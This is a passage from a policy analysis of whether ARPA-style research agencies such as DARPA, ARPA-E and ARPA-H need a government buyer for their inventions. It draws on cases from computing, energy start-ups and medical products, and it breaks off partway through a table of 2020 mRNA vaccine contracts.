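A private company invented the chip, and the Air Force and NASA bought it. None of this was a DARPA program, and NASA is not part of the Pentagon. The episode is good evidence that a government buyer can help create an industry, even when the buyer's own research programs missed the invention, but it does not show that DARPA's inventions needed such a buyer.

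### The internet took a different route

DARPA's work on computing began under J. C. R. Licklider, a scientist who wanted people to use computers directly rather than hand their problems to an operator. According to Bonvillian and Van Atta, Robert Sproull, then DARPA's director, thought computer development should be left to IBM. Licklider persuaded him that IBM was interested mainly in large machines that processed jobs in batches. DARPA instead paid universities, beginning with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to develop ways for many people to use one computer at the same time.

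The armed services played little part in choosing who would build ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA's program manager, Robert Taylor, chose a team that included Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a small research company, over the defence contractor Raytheon. He thought the team was a better cultural fit, according to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018).

Start-ups then turned the research into products. Telenet sold network access, and Cisco sold the routers that direct traffic between networks. Venture capitalists followed DARPA's programs to find promising technologies and treated a DARPA award as a sign that a small company was worth backing. Bonvillian and Van Atta describe this as a deliberate effort to get military equipment through the civilian market, since companies could put more money into computing than the military could through its purchases.

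The Pentagon became an early user when it adopted ARPANET technology for MILNET, a military network. But the companies that spread the internet through the economy did not have to wait for a military service to budget for it. In this respect, the internet is strong evidence against the view that DARPA needs its built-in customer.

It is weaker evidence that DARPA could have managed without earlier military buying. Between 1949 and 1959, federal money paid for 59 percent of the computer research at seven leading companies, including IBM, according to estimates that Mowery cites. IBM also supplied more than fifty large computers for an air-defence network. A forecast of 250 sales, including 50 to the federal government, influenced IBM's decision to put its 650 computer into full development. IBM eventually sold 1,800, mostly to other customers.

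By 1966 the government had no more than a tenth of the computers installed in the United States. DARPA's researchers were therefore inventing for an industry that already had many private customers, partly because the military had bought the industry's early machines. An agency in a field without a history of early government buying may not find companies and investors ready to take over its work.

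Even in computing, DARPA could not rely on private markets. Its program on high-definition displays failed to overcome Japan's lead in making flat screens. Its investment in the Connection Machine, a computer that used many processors at once, also failed, as did its efforts to commercialise digital chips made from gallium arsenide instead of silicon.

### Sun Microsystems and demand that DARPA paid for

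The computer workstation shows how DARPA could create a market without persuading the armed services to buy. DARPA's managers had noticed that the chips they wanted were becoming too complicated for existing design software, so they paid several universities to develop better tools. The work at Stanford produced two workstations. Sun Microsystems sold one and Silicon Graphics the other.

DARPA then paid for the university purchases that, by Khosla's account, made up about 80 percent of Sun's first-year orders. Researchers used the machines to design better chips, and manufacturers built some of those chips into more powerful workstations. Khosla thought that without DARPA's money, the researchers would have had to use free equipment from established companies such as IBM and Digital.

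The figure is one founder's recollection, and it does not show how many workstations Sun sold or how many the universities would have bought with other funds. Some of the remaining orders may have come from the military, since Bonvillian and Van Atta list the Pentagon among the first users of workstations. Even so, most of Sun's early customers were clearly universities, and much of their money came from a research agency.

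This arrangement combined funding with buying, because the workstations that were research equipment for DARPA were also sales for Sun. Sun could make those sales without waiting for a place in the Pentagon's budget. The universities knew what they needed the machines for and could test them in daily work.

A civilian agency could do the same when the people it funds are also likely users. This is easy for laboratory instruments and software, but harder for a power plant or a warehouse-sized battery. The method also covers only the first purchases. Sun still had to find customers who would spend their own money, which DARPA's grants could not guarantee.

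### When the military became a small customer

The government bought 48 percent of American semiconductors in 1960 but only 12 percent in 1977. The military still needed chips, but it had lost much of its influence over what companies made. It wanted chips that could withstand unusual heat and radiation and suppliers that would keep making them for as long as a weapon remained in service. Meeting these demands for a small order was a lot of trouble for a company with millions of commercial customers. By the 1970s, chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones.

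The Pentagon responded around 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, which paid companies to develop advanced chips for weapons. It favoured companies that made military systems, reasoning that they were more likely to use the results. Some leading chip makers, including Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, stayed out because they feared that security rules would stop them selling the technology elsewhere.

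The program was supposed to last six years and cost about $200 million, but it took ten years and nearly $900 million. Slomovic, writing before the program ended, reported that it had met the technical goal of its first phase, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of the time, but had had little success in getting the new chips into weapons. Mowery concludes that the program as a whole failed to meet its objectives, which he takes as a sign that the government had little influence in a market dominated by commercial products.

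The military had funded the research, knew what it wanted and could buy the results. It had been in much the same position in 1962, but chip makers then had almost no other customers. A buyer's influence therefore depends partly on its share of the market, and a built-in customer that accounts for a tenth of sales may have trouble directing a technology.

Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods and compete with Japan. The federal government paid half of its $200 million annual budget through DARPA, and industry paid the rest. The likely buyers of new manufacturing equipment were therefore helping to choose and fund the research.

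Even then, according to Mowery, the companies were not consistently willing to buy the resulting equipment. Some important American equipment makers left the business despite the consortium's support. American manufacturers did recover market share in the early 1990s, but Mowery attributes much of this to the troubles of Japanese companies and the growth of Korean and Taiwanese ones, which bought American equipment. SEMATECH's members evidently found it useful, since they kept supporting it after federal funding ended, but paying for its research did not commit them to buying what it produced.

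### Which fields suit the ARPA model?

David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that DARPA's success depended on a clear mission and on having the military as its single customer. Azoulay and colleagues conclude instead that the military's clear mission matters more to DARPA than the military's purchases. They point out that the military is no longer the main buyer of many technologies it needs, such as computers and microprocessors, and that DARPA has found other ways to influence those technologies.

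Their own account of where an ARPA-style agency makes sense requires a mission that managers can turn into measurable goals, but not a government buyer. ARPA-E could do this for electricity storage by asking for batteries with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, a figure that industry later adopted as a benchmark. A goal such as revolutionising our understanding of the human brain is less suitable, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand.

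The technology should also be at an early stage, with a lot of room for improvement. Azoulay and colleagues describe a technology's progress as an S-shaped curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the idea approaches its limits. An ARPA-style agency is most useful near the bottom of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have worked on it. It is less useful for pure science or for small improvements to established products.

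Finally, something should be stopping private companies from taking good ideas to market. Energy meets this condition because it is a legacy sector and its new products often need expensive demonstration plants. In defence, secrecy may prevent a company from selling its invention to anyone else. The drug industry has a better-established path to market, in which a start-up takes a drug through early trials and a larger company buys the start-up.

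This last condition complicates the case against civilian ARPAs. The lack of an easy route to a buyer is a reason to doubt that an agency's results will reach users, but it is also part of the reason for creating the agency, because public money would be less necessary if companies were already eager to develop such ideas. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the handover from research to development remains a major challenge for these agencies, especially without a public customer.

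The argument for putting the mission first is plausible, but it depends on separating the mission from the customer. A customer that knows its business can supply the mission, as the Pentagon did with stealth. The Pentagon may therefore have helped DARPA by explaining what it needed, even when it bought little of the result. The decline in the Pentagon's computer purchases shows that DARPA can work without being close to the main buyer, but not how it would do in a department with no experience of using the technology.

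Azoulay and colleagues also explain which fields seem suitable for the ARPA model, but they don't compare agencies that had customers with similar agencies that did not. They think the model is hard to evaluate because one very large success can justify many failures. If one project in a thousand produces something as important as the internet, a study of a few dozen projects will probably miss it, and a study that starts with the internet will make almost any feature of DARPA look important.

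### Other agencies with customers in government

IARPA and the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) allow a rough comparison, since both had possible users nearby. IARPA grew out of a research office that the CIA set up in 1998. Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, groups it with DARPA because both can draw on government support beyond the research stage.

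Early contact with the intelligence agencies may explain IARPA's transitions, but so may its independent testing. Much of its work is also in computing, which tends to be cheaper to try out than a new aircraft. IARPA's record is consistent with the theory that customers help, but it doesn't show how much they help.

HSARPA had customers too, but it lost much of its early staff, many of whom had come from DARPA. According to Bonvillian, a later under secretary worked to re-establish it between 2009 and 2013. HSARPA's troubles show that customers in the same department cannot make up for weak support from the department itself. They are little evidence of whether the Coast Guard would have bought good prototypes, because the original HSARPA never had a proper chance to produce them.

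A built-in customer does not guarantee success. The Navy abandoned *Sea Shadow* even though the Navy and DARPA were in the same department, and the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program had an interested military buyer throughout. Some technologies also don't need a built-in customer, since universities and private companies could buy workstations and network equipment.

For some products, though, a built-in customer is almost necessary. Only an air force has a use for a stealth bomber, so the makers of the F-117A could not have sold it to civilians while they waited for the US Air Force to change its mind. If a product has many possible users, another buyer may accept it when one refuses, and a research agency can sometimes pay for the first units itself.

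A customer can also help a project survive a change of program manager. Bonvillian and Van Atta note that military demand has often kept DARPA's work going through such changes. When that demand was weak, projects were more likely to stop, restart or change direction. An agency without a customer would need another way to keep projects going.

According to Bonvillian, DARPA was so impressed by ARPA-E's tech-to-market team that it hired the team's director to do the same job at DARPA. Evidently, DARPA still needed someone in that job even with the world's largest military as a customer.

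## What happens to ARPA-E's technologies without a federal buyer?

ARPA-E aims to hand its successful projects to private investors, who can keep a company going while it looks for customers. By March 2026 the agency had put $4.21 billion into more than 1,700 projects, and these had attracted nearly $15.2 billion in private capital, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026). These totals count money, patents and companies rather than sales, so it is much less clear how many of the resulting products anyone has bought.

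### Why energy is a hard market to enter

Utilities, manufacturers and building owners buy most energy equipment. A utility that wants to store electricity can already choose among batteries with known prices and years of use. A new battery has to connect to the same grid, meet the same safety rules and suit the people who will maintain it. If it fails, customers may lose power, and the utility will have to explain the purchase to its regulator.

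Customers also have little reason to pay extra for a new kind of battery, because the electricity it supplies is no better than electricity from an old one. The Air Force, by contrast, bought early chips at many times the price of the parts they replaced because a lighter missile was worth the money.

Suppose a start-up's first batteries cost $300 per kilowatt-hour of storage, while established ones cost $150. A utility would pay an extra $15 million to use the start-up's batteries in a 100,000-kilowatt-hour installation. If the start-up's costs fell by 20 percent each time its total output doubled, as costs did for some early semiconductors, its total output would have to grow about eightfold to bring the cost down to $150. By then, the established manufacturers would probably have cut their own prices.

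Bill Gates, who invests in clean energy, has argued that governments must help create demand for products that cost more at first. Canary Media's *ARPA-E's new focus* quotes him on green steel and cement, which have to compete with cheaper versions of the same material. Bonvillian and Van Atta point out that established companies may also resist a new technology because it threatens products they already sell.

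Venture capital is a poor fit for energy start-ups. A typical fund has about ten years to invest its clients' money and return it with a profit. An energy start-up may spend several of those years on a prototype and several more on a pilot plant, and then need hundreds of millions of dollars for a factory. A software company can usually find out whether people want its product much sooner and for much less money.

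*Technology Policy and Global Warming* (2010), by David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, argues against using the Apollo program or the Manhattan Project as a model for dealing with climate change. In both programs, the government chose the goal, paid for the work and was effectively the only customer. Mowery had told Congress in 2006 that DARPA depended on having a single customer. Climate technology needs companies and households around the world to spend their own money on it, so research funding has to come with policies that encourage them to adopt the results.

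DARPA's work on computing spread mostly without military orders, but ARPA-E can't count on its inventions spreading the same way. Computer networks let people do new things, while many energy inventions offer a cleaner or cheaper way to do something familiar.

### How ARPA-E looks for customers

ARPA-E deliberately funds research that other funders don't. Its staff call this looking for "white space", according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress ordered. White space includes new or neglected technical ideas and gaps left by other programs. Few investors or customers are therefore likely to be waiting for the results.

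The agency tries to make up for this by having teams study the market as part of their research. Each project has commercial milestones as well as technical ones, and ARPA-E can move money away from teams that miss them, according to the Department of Energy (2025). For example, a battery team might have to show that its cells survive a thousand charges and then find out what price a manufacturer would accept. The tech-to-market advisers help teams plan this work.

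Cheryl Martin, then ARPA-E's deputy director, described the approach in an interview, *Talking Energy Innovation with ARPA-E's Cheryl Martin, Part 2* (Stepp, 2013). For air conditioning, ARPA-E's staff worked out who made the equipment and how the companies in the supply chain were connected, then discussed these markets with the research teams. The agency also circulated lists of people looking for partners, so that a university group with a new material might meet a company that could use it.

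Cost sharing gives companies another reason to think about customers. Federal energy law normally requires the recipient to pay at least 20 percent of a research project's cost and 50 percent of a demonstration's, although the department can reduce these shares. At 20 percent, a company that wants $4 million from the government has to find $1 million elsewhere. An investor or industrial partner that provides the money has some stake in the outcome but has not promised to buy anything.

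ARPA-E also requires companies to manufacture their inventions in the United States. A company that breaks the terms of its award may lose its rights to the invention, according to the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General (2026). The manufacturing rule keeps some of the benefit of public research in the country, but it could make a product harder to sell if a foreign factory would be cheaper, since price matters so much in energy.

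### The Defense Department as a customer

Stepp asked Martin whether ARPA-E needed dedicated end users. She replied that the agency was creating something separate from DARPA, and that the Defense Department could still be a customer because it was the country's largest single energy user. She said ARPA-E had to "go out a little more and explore", but saw this as an opportunity rather than an obstacle.

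ARPA-E signed an agreement with the Defense Department and invited 30 program managers from DARPA and the armed services to a workshop to compare interests. The Navy picked up five air-conditioning projects to develop further. ARPA-E also spoke to the Navy before designing a program on combining different kinds of energy storage, so the Navy could influence the research from the start. The agency made separate agreements with Duke Energy, a large utility, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the industry, to give its teams places to test their inventions.

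Martin expected most of the demand for ARPA-E's technologies to come from companies. She thought the military might adopt a dozen of them or test some at a base. This seems realistic. The military needs cooling, batteries and power for remote bases, but it has less use for a cheaper way to run a city's electricity grid.

Her examples also include no purchases. The Navy was paying for more development, and neither Duke Energy nor the research institute had agreed to buy the technologies that passed its tests. By February 2017, 68 of more than 580 ARPA-E projects, or about 12 percent, had partnered with other government agencies for further development, according to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). This suggests that other agencies were useful partners for some projects but could not replace a built-in customer for most.

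### SCALEUP and the cost of a first factory

The average ARPA-E project has received about $2.5 million, which may pay for a prototype but rarely for a production line. ARPA-E therefore created SCALEUP, a program of larger awards for teams it has already funded. The current notice, *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*, offers $5 million to $20 million per project and remains open until September 2029.

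SCALEUP is meant to help companies through the valley of death by paying them to make their technology ready for commercial use. It has about $40 million a year, enough for two to eight awards. In August 2026 the National Academies recommended tripling the program to $120 million without taking the money from the rest of ARPA-E. Energy companies have few other sources of funds at this stage, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

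The larger budget would pay for six to 24 awards a year. That would be a real improvement, but $20 million is small compared with the several hundred million dollars a factory costs. SCALEUP also pays for production capacity rather than buying the product, as a built-in customer would. A company could use the award to build an excellent pilot line and then find no buyers for its batteries at the price it has to charge.

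### What the official totals leave out

ARPA-E's totals have grown quickly. The table compares figures from OMB, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* and the AAU. The last column shows private follow-on funding, which is the money projects raised from private sources after their awards, divided by the money ARPA-E had put in.

| Source and date | ARPA-E funding | Projects | Private follow-on funding | New companies | Follow-on per ARPA-E dollar |
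|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, February 2017 | $1.5 billion | Over 580 | Over $1.8 billion | At least 56 | $1.20 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, undated | $2 billion | Over 800 | $2.9 billion | 76 | $1.45 |
| AAU, March 2026 | $4.21 billion | Over 1,700 | Nearly $15.2 billion | 173 | $3.60 |

The AAU also reports 36 exits worth more than $22.3 billion in total. An exit is a sale, merger or stock-market listing that lets early investors recover their money. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the 2026 National Academies assessment gives similar figures for funding and companies. Grist's article on the same assessment puts the additional funding at more than $20 billion, a larger figure that may include public money as well as private investment.

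The rise from $1.20 to $3.60 is encouraging, but part of it probably reflects the extra time companies had to raise money. A company that won an award in 2010 had seven years to do so before the first count and sixteen before the last. Investors' interest in energy companies also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to ARPA-E.

Most projects had attracted no private follow-on funding when the Bipartisan Policy Center published its figures. The $2.9 billion went to 145 of more than 800 projects, or about 18 percent. This is not a bad result for an agency that takes large risks, and some of the other projects were probably too new to have raised anything. But it makes the average a poor guide to the typical project.

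ARPA-E (2026) says in a fact sheet that its investment of about $134 million in commercial fusion "catalyzed" more than $1.5 billion in private follow-on funding. There were 12 fusion companies when the agency entered the field in 2014, and several newer ones, including Zap Energy and Thea Energy, grew out of projects it funded. The grants plausibly helped, but the $1.5 billion is a total, and working out how much of it they caused would require knowing how much investors would have put into fusion without them.

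This money is not evidence that anyone has bought electricity from a fusion plant. Hiar quotes the National Academies describing the purpose of ARPA-E's awards as "enabling hand-off to funders with more resources". By this standard, a fusion company succeeds when it finds an investor, perhaps decades before it has a customer. The Potomac Institute's count of DARPA transitions used a stricter standard, so the two agencies' success rates are not directly comparable.

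Follow-on funding can also understate an agency's influence. Grist reports that about 40 percent of ARPA-E's grants led to "crowding in", where one team shows that a technology can work and other companies try to copy it. Those companies' investments may not appear in ARPA-E's totals. But some of these companies, too, might have entered the field anyway.

The 2017 assessment looked at individual companies. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that the successful cases all showed potential but none had yet transformed the energy industry, which it considered normal for such young technologies. Nine years later, the National Academies still wanted ARPA-E to improve how it measures its broader effects and publishes what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

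### Did the awards make a difference?

To estimate the effect of ARPA-E's awards, Anna Goldstein and her co-authors compared its early start-ups in 2020 with three groups of similar companies that did not get one: rejected ARPA-E applicants, start-ups funded by the Department of Energy's renewable energy office, and other clean-technology start-ups.

ARPA-E's start-ups obtained patents at about twice the rate of the others, according to Physics Today. Their business results were better than those of the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than those of either of the other two groups. Goldstein and her co-authors concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the valley of death for these companies within 10 to 15 years of their founding. Many venture funds would have had to return their investors' money by then.

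This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Companies that apply to ARPA-E may have unusually risky ideas, in which case the award might have helped the winners catch up with ordinary start-ups. Or ARPA-E may have picked the better applicants, who would have done well without the award. There were also few early ARPA-E start-ups, so a moderate advantage over the other groups might not have shown up in the study.

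The 2026 assessment has the same difficulty. It found that companies with an ARPA-E award went on to obtain more patents and follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants. This is good evidence that winners do better, but weaker evidence that the award is the reason, because ARPA-E employs experts to pick promising companies, which might have done well without it.

Sabrina Howell avoided this problem in *Financing Innovation* (2017), a study of the Energy Department's grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it. The two groups should be about equally promising on average, so a large difference in their later results is probably due to the grants.

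A first-phase grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 percent to 19 percent, and increased its patenting and revenue. Howell argued that the money helped companies build prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked. The government's approval seemed to matter less. Since the Energy Department was not a customer of these companies, the study is strong evidence that early public money can help a technology even when the funder will never buy it.

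The second-phase grants, of up to $1 million, did much less. They led to some more patents but had little effect on venture funding, partly because some of the most successful first-phase companies did not apply. This could be a reason for caution about expanding SCALEUP, though Howell's results for these smaller research grants do not show whether a $20 million award for a production line would work.

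Her method would be hard to repeat for ARPA-E because program directors do not have to follow the outside reviewers' scores. That freedom makes ARPA-style agencies attractive, but it also makes their results harder to evaluate. No score cleanly separates funded projects from rejected ones, and the projects that directors fund despite low scores may be unusual in ways that no database records.

### 1366 Technologies: from award to market

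1366 Technologies, a solar company that grew out of research at MIT, won a $4 million award in ARPA-E's first round in 2009. Solar manufacturers usually cast silicon into large blocks and saw them into thin wafers, which turns a lot of expensive silicon into dust. The company wanted to form each wafer directly from molten silicon. MIT Technology Review reported that the method could significantly lower the cost of solar electricity, and the National Academies included the company among their 2017 case studies.

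In 2011 the Energy Department also approved a $150 million loan guarantee for a factory, promising to repay the lender if 1366 could not. The company chose a site in upstate New York in 2015 but never built the factory.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies built more solar factories than the market needed, and ordinary panels became far cheaper. 1366 gained less of an advantage by saving silicon when finished wafers cost so little. It merged with another solar company in 2021 to form CubicPV, which planned to combine silicon with perovskite, a material that absorbs different parts of sunlight.

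Congress introduced large tax credits for American solar manufacturing in 2022, and CubicPV soon announced a US factory that would make enough wafers each year for 10 gigawatts of panels. The factory would have used the conventional method, not the one ARPA-E had funded. CubicPV cancelled it in February 2024, citing a collapse in wafer prices and rising construction costs.

ARPA-E's $4 million appears to have succeeded as a research award, since 1366 showed that it could make wafers in a new way. A first buyer alone may not have been enough to keep the company going. A guaranteed order in 2011 might have got the factory built, and the company might then have reduced its costs through experience, as the early chip makers did. But the buyer would have had to keep paying more than the market price while Chinese competitors cut their prices. The early chip makers faced no foreign industry on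 that scale.

Natron Energy, which developed sodium-ion batteries with ARPA-E's help, had a similar problem at a later stage. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion plant in North Carolina, but the company failed to find investors and closed in 2025. Grist attributes this to President Trump's re-election, which it says reduced private interest in electric vehicles, although a company's failure usually has several causes. The largest SCALEUP award would have paid for less than 2 percent of the plant.

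Fervo Energy has done much better. It drills deep wells to generate electricity from underground heat, and ARPA-E began supporting it in 2019. After several successful demonstrations, it listed its shares on the stock market in 2026. It is also making agreements with Google to power data centres in Nevada. Google needs electricity at all hours, which solar panels cannot provide on their own, so Fervo's electricity is more valuable to it than ordinary electricity. Three companies are not a representative sample, but Fervo's experience suggests that a private customer with an unusual need and enough money can do some of what the Air Force did for chips.

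### What federal support remains in 2026

ARPA-E has $350 million for fiscal year 2026, down from $460 million the year before, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Trump administration asked for $200 million for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Congress had not settled on a 2027 amount by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy bill.

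The agency is still starting large programs. In April 2026 it committed $135 million to fusion, about as much as it had spent on commercial fusion in the previous twelve years. The American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026) reported the commitment alongside the administration's proposal to cut the agency's budget by 43 percent. If Congress accepted the cut and set aside $120 million for SCALEUP without adding money, $80 million would remain for everything else. This is presumably why the National Academies asked for the SCALEUP increase to come on top of the existing budget.

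The department's support for full-scale demonstrations has changed more. Latitude Media reported that its Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which helped pay for projects too large for ARPA-E, no longer exists. Congress gave clean energy demonstrations no new money for 2026, down from $50 million the year before.

A lot of older money remains, but Congress has been moving it to nuclear power. The 2026 budget law transferred $3.1 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law to demonstrations of small nuclear reactors. The House committee's bill for 2027 would move another $2.675 billion to reactors, taking it from accounts that include renewable energy, clean energy demonstrations and carbon dioxide transport. The administration and the House committee both proposed no money for wind, solar or hydrogen research in 2027.

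The department's loan programs have survived too, and Congress gave them more money in its 2025 tax and spending law. The administration's 2026 budget request again reflected its priorities, with $750 million to support loan guarantees for nuclear reactors, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?*. A loan guarantee can help a company that already has a customer build a plant, but it is less useful to a company like 1366, whose lender would want to know who would buy the wafers.

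A small-reactor company whose ARPA-E funding ends in 2026 can therefore apply for federal money for the next stage, while a solar company with an equally good prototype will find much less available. The next administration could change this, perhaps before either company has finished its first plant.

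## Who would buy what ARPA-H develops?

ARPA-H belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which also runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare spends more than $1 trillion a year, making it richer than DARPA's built-in customer, but it mostly pays for care that doctors have chosen and hospitals have provided. It does not order new inventions the way the Air Force ordered the F-117A.

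### From prototype to patient

Suppose an ARPA-H team develops a small implant for people with heart failure. It measures pressure in an artery near the lungs and alerts a nurse several days before the patient would need to be hospitalized. The prototype has worked in animals and a few volunteers, and the ARPA-H award is about to end.

The team now needs an investor or a device manufacturer to pay for a large clinical trial. Most people with heart failure are over 65, so any investor will want to know whether Medicare will cover the implant. Nobody can promise that yet, because Medicare will want to see the trial results first.

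If the trial goes well, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective. Approval lets the manufacturer sell the implant but does not oblige anyone to pay for it.

Medicare applies a different test, because the law generally lets it cover only treatment that is "reasonable and necessary" for its own patients. The FDA might accept a trial of people who were mostly in their sixties and had few other illnesses, while Medicare's staff might want to know whether the implant helps an 82-year-old who also has kidney disease. Medicare can make one decision for the whole country or leave it to the regional contractors that process its claims, and the contractors sometimes disagree.

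Even a favourable decision may not be enough, because the payment also has to cover the cost. If the implant costs $18,000 and Medicare pays the hospital $16,000 for the whole procedure, the hospital loses money on every patient. Private insurers make their own decisions, and some may want proof that the implant works better than something cheaper, such as a weekly phone call from a nurse.

The hospital then has to buy the implants and employ someone to monitor the readings, though it may have little financial reason to do so. If the implant works, fewer patients will need a hospital bed, so Medicare will save money and the hospital may lose income. Finally, a cardiologist has to recommend the implant and the patient has to agree to the procedure.

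The FDA approved CardioMEMS, a real device of this kind, in May 2014, but Medicare did not adopt a national policy of covering such sensors until January 2025. That policy covered only patients who took part in an approved study. Before then, some patients received the device because their regional contractor paid for it. CardioMEMS belonged to a large manufacturer that could afford to wait, but a start-up whose investors wanted their money back within ten years might have closed.

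If an investor, the FDA, Medicare, a hospital and a doctor each had an 80 percent chance of saying yes, and their decisions were independent, the implant would have only a 33 percent chance of reaching a patient. The real odds are probably better, since a convincing trial would impress all of them. The military route also has many decision-makers, but most of them answer to the Secretary of Defense, while nobody has similar authority over investors, insurers, hospitals and doctors.

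### The largest purchaser does not control health care

Sampat and Cook-Deegan (2021) made this argument in *An ARPA for Health Research?*, published while Congress was considering the new agency. In defence, they wrote, one major buyer had a clear mission that helped set priorities, and in DARPA's early years that buyer was also the main user of the agency's technologies. In health, many organisations develop and use a new technology, and many products need costly regulatory approval first. The federal government is the world's largest single purchaser of health care, but it has less control over health care than over the military.

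The White House conceded much of this when it proposed ARPA-H. Its concept paper said DARPA served "a single customer" (quoted in Sekar and Gallo, 2023, *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*). It said ARPA-H would need to "pioneer new approaches" because health inventions would have to suit patients, hospitals, physicians, drug companies and payers.

Anita Jones's later argument about civilian ARPAs mainly concerned how to learn what users will adopt. Sampat and Cook-Deegan worried at least as much about how ARPA-H would choose what to work on. Hundreds of patient groups compete for federal research money, and some lobby better than others. The first proposals for ARPA-H named cancer, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes. Campaigners for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, then persuaded Congress to add it, and groups for rare diseases asked for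 attention too. Sampat and Cook-Deegan wanted the agency to define the health outcomes it wanted, rank them openly and work backwards to the research.

ARPA-H instead leaves much of the choice to its program managers, within priorities that change with the administration. Early in 2023 it had four broad focus areas, including health systems that can withstand a crisis. Its budget request for 2027 has five, which it ties to the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda. The Pentagon's priorities also change, but the Army will need helicopters whoever is president. A health program that suits one administration may lose support under the next, before the research is finished.

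Sampat and Cook-Deegan's comparison makes the Pentagon look more united than it was. It is more convincing about Medicare, which has an enormous budget but little freedom to spend it on a particular invention. Medicare could not order 10,000 heart implants to help a start-up build its first factory. The government does place orders in some other parts of health care.

### Where the government places orders

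One of these is biodefence, meaning protection against epidemics and biological weapons. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for such emergencies, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores the finished products. Both belong to an office in the same department as ARPA-H. The House's 2027 spending bill provides $3.6 billion for that office, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. An ARPA-H team with a treatment for anthrax would therefore have a built-in customer.

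The government first tried to create this market through purchases alone. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy products for the stockpile. That November the department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department would pay only on delivery. VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed its deadlines, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006.

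Congress created BARDA the same month, partly to pay companies during the expensive years between early research and delivery. VaxGen had a buyer, a price and a clear specification, but it had to fund those years itself, and a promise to buy is worth much less to a company that may not survive until delivery.

A smallpox drug called TPOXX did better, even though it had almost no private customers because smallpox no longer infects anyone. In 2011 BARDA signed a contract worth about $433 million with the drug's maker, SIGA Technologies, to supply the stockpile. SIGA began deliveries in 2013, five years before the FDA approved the drug. The government could buy it before approval because it was preparing for an emergency and did not have to persuade an insurer or a hospital.

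The Department of Veterans Affairs is a different kind of customer. It runs about 170 medical centres, employs their doctors and buys their drugs. Its patients often stay with it for life, so it benefits when a treatment prevents illness years later. When effective but very expensive hepatitis C pills arrived in the mid-2010s, many public insurers restricted them to the sickest patients. The department got extra money from Congress and negotiated lower prices, and by 2019 it had started more than 100,000 veterans on the new drugs.

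The department could do the same for the heart implant, testing it in its own hospitals and keeping the savings if fewer veterans needed hospital stays. But it is separate from ARPA-H's department, so the health secretary cannot tell it to take part. It would also have little use for a device for newborns.

| | BARDA and the stockpile | Veterans' hospitals | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ARPA-H's department | Yes | No | Yes |
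| Helps choose the problem | Yes, from a list of threats | Sometimes, through its own doctors | Rarely |
| Helps test the product | Pays for trials | Can run trials | Can require a study as a condition of payment |
| Orders products | Yes, sometimes before approval | Yes, for its own patients | No, it mainly pays claims |
| Main limitation | Covers only emergencies | Covers only veterans | Depends on the choices of doctors and hospitals |

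Sampat and Cook-Deegan are therefore right about most of ARPA-H's work, such as its research on cancer and joint disease. Their argument is weaker for biodefence, where a federal purchase order can make a large difference, as it did for the messenger RNA vaccines of 2020.

### How government orders created a market for mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists can design a new vaccine within days because they only have to change the instructions. DARPA wanted that speed to protect troops against unexpected diseases and biological weapons.

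In 2011 DARPA awarded $33.1 million to a partnership led by the German company CureVac. Two years later it awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, a young American company. Some of Moderna's award paid for work on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. In a small trial in 2019, people who received Moderna's mRNA made protective antibodies.

The technology was promising by then, but no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine. Moderna had tested vaccines against two strains of bird flu, which produced good immune responses, but it would continue the work only with outside funding. In 2016, BARDA had offered Moderna up to $125 million for a Zika vaccine, and then the epidemic faded. Moderna could attract investors, and raised about $600 million when it listed its shares in 2018, but few customers would pay for a vaccine against an outbreak that might never come.

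Covid-19 changed this within months. BARDA and the Pentagon's contracting staff signed the following agreements in 2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

| Date | Company | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Moderna | Up to $483 million | Trials and more manufacturing |
| July 22 | Pfizer, with its partner BioNTech | $1.95 billion | 100 million doses |
| July 26 | Moderna | Up to $472 million | A larger final trial |
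| August 11 | Moderna | Up to $1.525 billion | 100 million doses |

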